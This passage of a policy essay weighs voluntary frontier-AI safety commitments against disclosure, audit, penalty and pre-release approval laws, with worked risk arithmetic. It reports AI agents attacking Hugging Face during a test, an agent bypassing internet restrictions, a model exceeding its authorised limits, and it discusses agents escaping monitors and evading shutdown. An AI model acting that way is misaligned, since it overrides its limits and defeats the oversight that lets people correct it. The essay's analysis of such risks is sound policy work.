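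This matters more for some risks than for others. A developer's chance of losing control of an agent during a test depends mainly on how many tests it runs and how carefully. If the six signatories do most of the world's frontier training and become more careful, these accidents should fall roughly in proportion.

Deliberate misuse is more like the trade in synthetic DNA, because an attacker can look for the model with the weakest safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are especially hard to control because users can alter them and the developer cannot withdraw them. According to Fortune, the government's review framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. None of these companies signed the Accord. Better safeguards at the six signatories would do little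 to stop an attacker who could get what he needed from one of these models, although an American law might also be hard to apply to them.

Leaving open-weight models out of the review may also cost their developers sales, even though they did nothing wrong and had no clear way to submit their models. Some people in the industry told Fortune that customers might prefer closed models that the government seems to have approved.

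The regime can also miss a risk by reviewing models at the wrong stage of development. The June order set up a review before public release, which makes sense if the main danger is what customers will do with a model. But the July attack on Hugging Face happened during a developer's own test, and a government reviewer who first saw a model a month before launch could be too late to prevent a similar incident. The Accord is better designed for this because its controls apply during training as well as deployment.

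### Who checks?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) provides the best evidence on whether AI companies keep their voluntary promises. It used a rubric and public information to score companies against the 2023 commitments. OpenAI, one of the first seven to sign, scored highest with 83 percent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13 percent.

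A low score could mean that a company did little or that it disclosed little. Apple had also had only about a year to act when the study appeared, half as long as the first signatories. The researchers acknowledged that it was highly uncertain from public information what companies had done. They blamed the design of the commitments, because the government had created no mechanism for monitoring them and the wording was often too vague to tell what a company had to do to comply. They recommended tailoring commitments more closely to particular companies and writing them so that the public could verify compliance.

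OpenAI's score illustrates why compliance is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI had done more than any other company to show that it was keeping its promises, but a year later its agents attacked Hugging Face. A company can publish reports, test its models and fund research, as it promised, and still run a dangerous test in a badly sealed environment.

The Accord should improve on the 2023 commitments by bringing in outside auditors. But Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI audits, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that it does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She explains that an auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to leave the largest risks out of its report. Two companies could then both comply after audits of very different quality. Desai's firm would gain from stricter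 rules on who may audit, but the gap is real, and Fortune described much the same one in July 2023. According to Business Standard, the Accord has no common auditor and no single method of testing.

Desai warns that smaller developers could drop out if stricter rules make audits too expensive. Verification would then improve, but the audits would cover fewer developers. She suggests scaling the audit to the risk, which would reduce this problem, but someone would first have to decide which developers are risky.

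By early December 2026 there was almost nothing for an auditor to report on. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House's task force adopted its charter in October. The task force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

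On this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. This gap may be harmless if the auditor spends January learning how the company works. It may even help if the auditor can object to weak standards while the company is still writing them. However, an auditor who helps write the standards is less independent when judging them.

### OpenAI's outside evaluators

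OpenAI has gone further than the Accord's timetable required. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. It said this work supported its commitments under the Accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes what each organisation will do.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
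|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
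| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These agreements give outside evaluators far more information than the researchers who scored the 2023 commitments had. Depending on the project, evaluators can see unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. They can also question the staff who did the work.

Apollo's terms for publication are fairly strong. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Readers should therefore be able to tell that something is missing, even if they can't tell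 what.

The largest gap is that, according to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The evaluators may discover that a model is dangerous or that a monitor misses things. But the projects are not designed to detect whether executives ignore a warning from staff, as they reportedly did before the July attack.

Outsiders also have little evidence of how many incidents there have been. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and the count depends heavily on what qualifies as an incident. Still, if even a quarter of the alleged incidents were serious, the handful of well-known cases would give a very incomplete picture of the harm that the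 voluntary regime did not prevent.

### Promises that changed

OpenAI's agreements with evaluators also test whether voluntary commitments last, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more. On 12 September, he pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. The November agreements are short pilots in which evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and are limited in whom they may talk to. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but concludes that they don't fulfil the pledge, and notes that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge when it announced them.

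Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary, given what Altman had already promised. Being fired may have made the three judge OpenAI more harshly, but they had worked closely on an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and knew what access evaluators had been given. A more charitable reading is that OpenAI is building up to full access, since it describes the agreements as a first phase and plans a longer project with Transluce in early 2027. If the later phases don't widen access, this reading will be hard to defend.

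In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a more important promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its safety framework, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The reason for such a condition is that if one developer stops while its rivals carry on, the public may face much the same danger, only from less careful companies. A lone pause might even make things worse by putting a careless company in front. But if every developer adopted the same condition, at most one would have to pause, because at most one can have a significant lead over all the others. In a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners, none would have to.

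The change therefore shows a weakness in promises that each company makes alone. Anthropic's strict original pledge lasted until competition made keeping it look like too great a disadvantage. A cotton merchant who broke his word could lose his place in the trade, but an AI developer that drops a safety pledge may just get some bad publicity. Its competitors have no reason to stop dealing with it, and its customers may prefer the faster product.

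### The pauses of 2026

Developers did restrain themselves later that year, even though it slowed their work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

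In September an agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions during training. The company said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

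This is better evidence of durability than anything in the 2023 commitments. No law forced OpenAI to accept delays, which put a developer at a disadvantage when rivals release new models every few weeks. The shelved model is evidence against the claim that developers will never put safety ahead of a launch.

But the pauses don't replace the kind of promise that Anthropic withdrew. Most came after something had gone wrong, whereas a commitment to pause is meant to make a company stop beforehand. The companies also decided for themselves what to stop, when to stop and when to start again, so a company that paused in August could decide differently the next time without breaking any promise.

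Caution was also in the companies' own interests. A business customer doesn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a company whose agents have just attacked another firm has reason to worry about lawsuits. Basu reports that on the day Altman launched a new set of products, he said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". These pressures are useful, but they work best for risks that customers, investors or identifiable victims notice. They would do less to restrain a developer whose model was reliable for paying customers but was also slightly more useful to someone building a weapon.

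In the opening example, a one-in-sixteen chance each year of a code collapsing was enough for a law to break even. Nobody can estimate that chance for frontier AI with any confidence. But the voluntary regime relies on companies keeping their word, and its record so far is poor. In 2026 one leading developer dropped its best-known safety promise, and another delivered much less than its chief executive had pledged two months earlier.

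### How voluntary is it?

These commitments are all voluntary in that a company faces no legal penalty for breaking them, but companies might not have made them without pressure. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a government that obtains access to models through back channels, on terms it sets case by case. They quote Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who calls this arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". A company that agrees to an informal request from officials may be public-spirited, or it may want to stay on good terms with a government that can hurt its business. Outsiders can't easily tell which, so the company's cooperation is weak evidence of what it would do if the government were less interested.

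Industry also pressures the government. Trump called off the May signing after a phone call from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, who reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. If industry allies can stop even a voluntary order, companies have less reason to fear a compulsory one.

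The Accord's signatories still had reason to worry about mandatory rules. Days before the cancelled signing, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the president's side of politics had urged him to make testing mandatory. The summer's incidents then made the case for regulation much stronger. The Accord therefore looks at least partly like an attempt to forestall such rules, although its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and promise to carry out the controls whether or not a law requires them.

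The signatories and officials drew different conclusions from the signing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the matter as largely settled. If companies come to share Sacks's view, they will have less to fear from neglecting the Accord.

The federal government's next assessment may come too early to show whether the companies have kept their promises. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the deadline for the companies' minimum standards and first board reviews.

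## Would a successful frontier-AI regime count against statutory requirements?

Suppose the voluntary regime for frontier AI does much better from now on, and by the end of 2029 the Accord's six signatories have kept their promises, outside auditors have found few serious problems, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe. That record would be a good reason not to require official approval before each release, but a poor reason to drop disclosure laws and very weak evidence that the risk of a rare disaster was low.

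### Trust, markets and law

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees no need for new laws. "The market forces are already there," he said in September 2026, as reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026). He thinks developers should go as fast as they can and pause if they feel they are losing control. Mark Zuckerberg gave fuller reasons in a post quoted in *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe* (Martin, 2026). He wrote that a developer that neglects alignment will fall behind, and that one whose models cause harm faces "significant liability".

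Self-interest prevents some harm, but a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion takes a risk that could cause $2 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a quarter of that loss.

The Trump administration reaches the same conclusion as Huang. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan's main objection to rules is that they would slow America down, which would apply whether or not the voluntary regime was working.

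OpenAI has asked for both public trust and mandatory regulation. On 9 September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, published an essay calling for mandatory national safety rules and endorsing four California bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. Six days later Sam Altman said "the world should trust that we are going to do the right thing". He added that companies would "slow down or stop" if they couldn't keep safety well ahead of their models' capabilities. These positions are compatible if OpenAI trusts itself more than its rivals. OpenAI may also support a law partly for commercial reasons, since a law would raise its rivals' costs.

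Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wants governments to use the AI industry's work without leaving the industry in charge. In mid-2026 AI executives proposed to the G7 governments that companies share in oversight through a common standards body. In *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026), Wheeler urged governments to accept, provided that officials and civil society took part and the standards were enforceable. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. If he is right, a perfect record under the Accord would partly reflect how easy the companies had made it to comply.

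The law professor Zephyr Teachout distrusts any special AI regime. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues for strengthening ordinary liability, consumer and criminal law and adding safety laws. She reasons that investors won't fund a product with a high risk of liability, so companies won't build it. She points out that lawsuits made cars safer and forced drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed.

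But investors may be less cautious than Teachout expects. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the two companies were warning of grave danger from their own models when they needed new capital before listing their shares. The warnings may even have helped by making the companies look like careful market leaders. Liability also has the same limit as self-interest, because a court can't collect $2 trillion from a company worth $500 billion.

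Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, agrees in *Slippery slop* that existing law already applies to AI companies. She wants prosecutors to use it now, but she also thinks Congress must legislate and should consider mandatory testing. If she and Teachout are right about existing law, a successful voluntary regime would succeed partly because of the threat of lawsuits, so it would not show how developers behave without legal pressure.

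### An industry-run regulator

In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

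An article in Lawfare, an online legal magazine, argues for this model. It describes AI risk as a collective action problem, in which developers might all prefer to be careful but any one that is careful alone falls behind the others. A regulator with power over all of them could remove that disadvantage, and an industry-run regulator could draw on the companies' expertise.

FINRA, however, is not voluntary. It enforces statutes and industry standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees and approves its work. Ramzanali and Lenhart also quote the campaign group Better Markets, which finds "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. Hassabis's plan is therefore a form of co-regulation, and if it worked, it would be evidence for a co-regulatory statute.

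The companies have twice signed documents that allow for a law. The Accord states that codification may later make sense. According to Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count*, the 2023 commitments were to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". So when the companies made those commitments, a law was expected to follow even if they kept every promise.

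### Years without a catastrophe

In November 2026, the law firm Baker Botts noted that no incident disclosed by the leading developers had caused more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths (*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). That is some reassurance, but when disasters are rare, each additional year without one adds very little.

Suppose every year has the same probability q of a catastrophe and the years are independent. The chance of n clean years in a row is then (1 − q)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the record is compatible with any q that would produce such a run at least 5 percent of the time. The largest such value is

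q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Three years without an incident are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 63 percent. After ten such years the upper limit is still 26 percent, and it takes almost 300 to bring it down to 1 percent.

This doesn't mean that the risk is anywhere near 63 percent. It means that someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent must have other grounds for thinking so. Suppose a legislator considers it equally likely that the yearly risk is 1 percent or 10 percent. After three clean years, she should still put the chance of the higher figure at

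0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.99³) ≈ 43 percent.

After ten years it is 28 percent. She has learned something, but hardly enough to settle whether to pass a law.

Assuming constant risk also favors the regime, because developers keep releasing more capable models. If the risk were 2 percent in the first year and doubled annually, the chance of three years without harm would be 87 percent, and the risk in the fourth year would be 16 percent.

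### Near misses and audits

Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so researchers can learn from them sooner. For an agent's escape from a test environment to end in disaster, monitors might have to miss the escape and attempts to shut the agent down might have to fail. If agents escape 20 times a year and one escape in 1,000 ends in disaster, the yearly risk of disaster is about 2 percent.

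Counting escapes gives the figure of 20, but not the one-in-1,000 chance that an escape leads to disaster. By the formula above, 20 harmless escapes are compatible with a 14 percent chance of disaster from each. Developers have to estimate that chance by testing the safeguards, which they can do hundreds of times a year. If monitors miss one escape in ten and shutdown fails one time in 100, both will fail one time in 1,000, provided the failures are independent. But an agent clever enough to evade a monitor may also be good at avoiding shutdown, and then the true figure could be much higher.

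Near misses are better evidence that a regime is failing than that it is working. A rise in serious near misses is a reason to act at once, but a fall might mean either that safeguards have improved or that companies are reporting less.

Auditors can help by examining safeguards before they fail, if they have access to the material they need. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research produced a 91-page account after the Hugging Face attack. But The Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, cites a Reuters report that outsiders investigating an OpenAI hacking incident found gaps in the material they first received and didn't get all the relevant records until their final visit. If they had stopped before that visit, their audit would have looked just as complete to the public.

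The best evidence that a voluntary regime is working would come from incident reports and audits, but a legislature can't rely on either if companies may choose what to report and what to show auditors. It would be odd to cite the regime's success as a reason not to require the information needed to confirm it.

### If the regime lapses

In the opening example, harm is 20 units while the code works, and a law would cut it to 10 at a cost of 15. Let p be the chance in a given year that the code lapses and harm returns to 100. Expected harm under the code is 20 + 80p, so the law is worth

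(20 + 80p) − 10 − 15 = 80p − 5.

The law's value is positive when p exceeds 6.25 percent, the one-in-sixteen chance mentioned earlier. At 10 percent the law is worth 3, and at 2 percent it is worth −3.4. A good record can't easily show whether a regime's p is below this threshold, since ruling out a p above 6.25 percent at 95 percent confidence would take 47 years without a lapse.

The formula covers a single year, as if a legislature could replace a failed code by the next. Suppose instead that a law takes L years to arrive after a lapse. The law wastes 5 units in each year that the code would have worked anyway. Without it, society loses 75 units in each year between the lapse and the law's arrival. On average the code works for (1 − p)/p years before it lapses, so passing the law now is better if

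75L > 5 × (1 − p)/p, which means p > 1/(15L + 1).

| Delay between lapse and law | Yearly chance of lapse above which it is better to legislate now |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% |
| 1 year | 6.25% |
| 8 years | 0.8% |

About eight years separated Congress's order for a rule on automatic braking from the rule's original deadline. A legislature that slow should act even if it puts the chance of a lapse at only 1 percent a year. If it could respond within three months, it could reasonably wait even if the regime were much more likely to lapse.

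The calculation leaves out two things that would make waiting riskier for AI. Companies are most likely to abandon a promise during a close race, when they may also be taking the greatest risks, so a lapse could do more harm than the average year without rules. Some harms are also irreversible, and a law passed after them can't make up for the delay.

### Four kinds of requirement

In December 2026 the laws and bills on frontier AI contained at least four kinds of requirement, and the regime's success would affect the case for each differently. A bill's opponents often speak of "regulation" as if it were one thing with one cost.

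| Requirement | Position in December 2026 | How far success would weaken the case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Law in California and, from January 2027, New York | Very little |
| Independent audit | Required in Illinois from 2028 | Somewhat, if voluntary audits were good |
| Penalties for breaking one's own framework | Law in California | Little |
| Approval before release | Not required by these state laws | A great deal |

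*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. A year later he signed S.B. 53, which mainly requires developers to disclose their precautions. Voluntary safety frameworks seem to have made the modest laws easier to pass, which supports the view that successful self-regulation makes codification more feasible. But the frameworks may also have limited what legislators were willing to ask for.

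S.B. 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. S.B. 53 sets deadlines that vary with the incident's severity, as does the EU AI Act's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

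These duties would cost little for companies that already publish frameworks. In the invented example, a lapse costs 80 units, so a disclosure law that costs 1 unit a year covers its cost if it cuts the yearly chance of a lapse by 1.25 percentage points. The law might do that just by making it harder for companies to drop a promise quietly. It also binds large developers that never joined the voluntary regime.

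A disclosure law can help attackers if it makes companies describe their weaknesses in detail. Legislators have dealt with this by letting companies redact or summarise the published version, which is reasonable as long as officials can see the original.

Legislators disagree more about **independent audits**. CSIS reports that they added mandatory outside evaluation to S.B. 53 but later removed it, and that they also removed it from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California and New York only require developers to say whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois's S.B. 315 requires annual audits from 2028, but the text of the EU AI Act doesn't require third-party evaluation.

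If all the leading developers hired capable auditors and gave them full access for several years, an audit law would add less than it would today. It would still define who counts as independent and stop a company from dismissing its auditor after a bad report. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, California is about to start designating and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks. Private experts would do the testing, and the state would decide who was qualified.

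Under S.B. 53, California can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that doesn't follow the framework it published. If developers already keep their promises, the rule burdens them little and changes little until keeping a promise becomes expensive. The rule is therefore most useful against lapses at that point, which a good record can't rule out.

The penalty has to be large enough to deter a developer that might not be caught. If breaking a promise saves the developer $300 million and the chance of detection is 50%, a penalty below $600 million won't deter it. A penalty also can't stop a developer from rewriting its framework first, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it withdrew its promise to pause. And it gives companies a reason to promise less, or to make promises too vague for anyone to prove a breach. To prevent this, a legislature could set minimum contents for frameworks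 or require public notice before a company weakens one.

**Approval before release** is the most burdensome of the four requirements, because it delays harmless models as well as dangerous ones and needs officials who can tell them apart. If developers had a long and well-audited record of holding back unsafe models, officials would seldom need to overrule them, and routine approval would mostly add delay. Release approval would also miss accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face attack.

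Some federal proposals would instead let officials intervene in exceptional cases. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

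Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. Baker Botts reports that the government could block only models that posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to agree. Critics doubt that anyone would ever use the power, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

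The success of voluntary regulation is a weaker argument against these emergency powers than against routine approval, since officials would rarely use them if developers behaved well. The government also already blocks models, with little legal structure for doing so. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider this kind of intervention less transparent and less stable than a statute. If Congress passed no law because the voluntary regime was working, it would leave that improvised power in place.

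### The case for waiting

The best reason to wait is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of what a law would regulate. Four scholars on the Broadband Breakfast panel agreed that tools for verifying what AI can do were falling behind. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin counts verification among the hard constraints on any AI regime and warns that some kinds of regulation would be counterproductive. A regulator who must approve models without a reliable test will either block safe ones or approve dangerous ones.

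This is a strong argument against detailed technical standards and routine approval. But without a reliable way to measure whether a model is safe, no one can show that the voluntary regime has made models safe. A company also doesn't need better science to report that its agent broke into someone else's computers. The panel expected consensus soonest on transparency and incident reporting.

Statutes also go out of date. American bills often define which developers they cover partly by the computing power used in training. If companies learn to build equally dangerous models with less, a fixed threshold will miss them. Legislators can reduce this problem by letting a regulator update the details. The EU, for example, can designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk. Giving officials this discretion makes companies less certain about what the law will require.

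Another safeguard is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the invented example, a three-year law wastes 15 units if the code would have held throughout, a fifth of what society loses in one year without a law after a lapse. The main danger is that the law works and legislators let it expire because they take its good record to mean it is no longer necessary, the same mistake they might otherwise make about a code.

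Congress has also considered time limits on preemption. A June draft from two House members would have displaced state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft and, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, now wants to displace only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-author hasn't agreed (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In early December lawmakers were still divided over preemption (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

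People worry about compliance costs mainly because large companies can absorb them and small ones may not be able to. Several proposals therefore exempt smaller developers. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's framework for legislation would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. Such exemptions reduce coverage, and a small company could still build something dangerous.

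Voluntary standards can also favour large companies. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for an exemption from competition law so that leading developers could agree on safety standards, Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the plan a "cartel by any other name". Gomez has an obvious interest, but so do the companies that would write the standards. A public rulemaking would at least let him object before the rules took effect.

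A law might also make careful companies less careful, if they cut back to what it requires. Suppose a weak law replaces the code in the invented example and harm rises from 20 units to 30. The 10 extra units of harm and the law's cost of 15 leave society 25 units worse off. The 2023 commitments carried some of this risk, because the companies had promised to keep them only until regulation covered the same issues. The Accord's signatories, by contrast, say they will keep their controls whether or not a law requires them.

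Legislators can reduce the risk by writing the law as a minimum and leaving liability in place, so that a careless company can still lose a lawsuit even if it meets the minimum. Disclosure also lets customers see which companies do more. These measures don't guarantee that companies will keep doing more than the law requires, so the objection is strongest against a law that requires much less than companies already do.

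### Laws triggered by failure

If waiting is dangerous because of delay, a legislature can remove much of that delay by passing a law now that takes effect only if the voluntary regime fails. Companies keep their freedom while the regime works, and they know what will happen if it fails. On the figures above, cutting the delay from eight years to three months raises the tolerable annual chance of a lapse from under 1 percent to 21 percent.

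The trigger must be something that happens before a catastrophe, which might be a signatory leaving the regime, a missed audit, a concealed incident or a serious escape. Outsiders have to be able to see the event, so a triggered law still needs compulsory disclosure. The law also needs trained staff and a budget in advance, or nobody will be able to enforce the duties when they begin. The duties should take effect automatically, because ministers can leave a reserve power unused, as British ministers did with section 40.

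Drafting the trigger is difficult. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.
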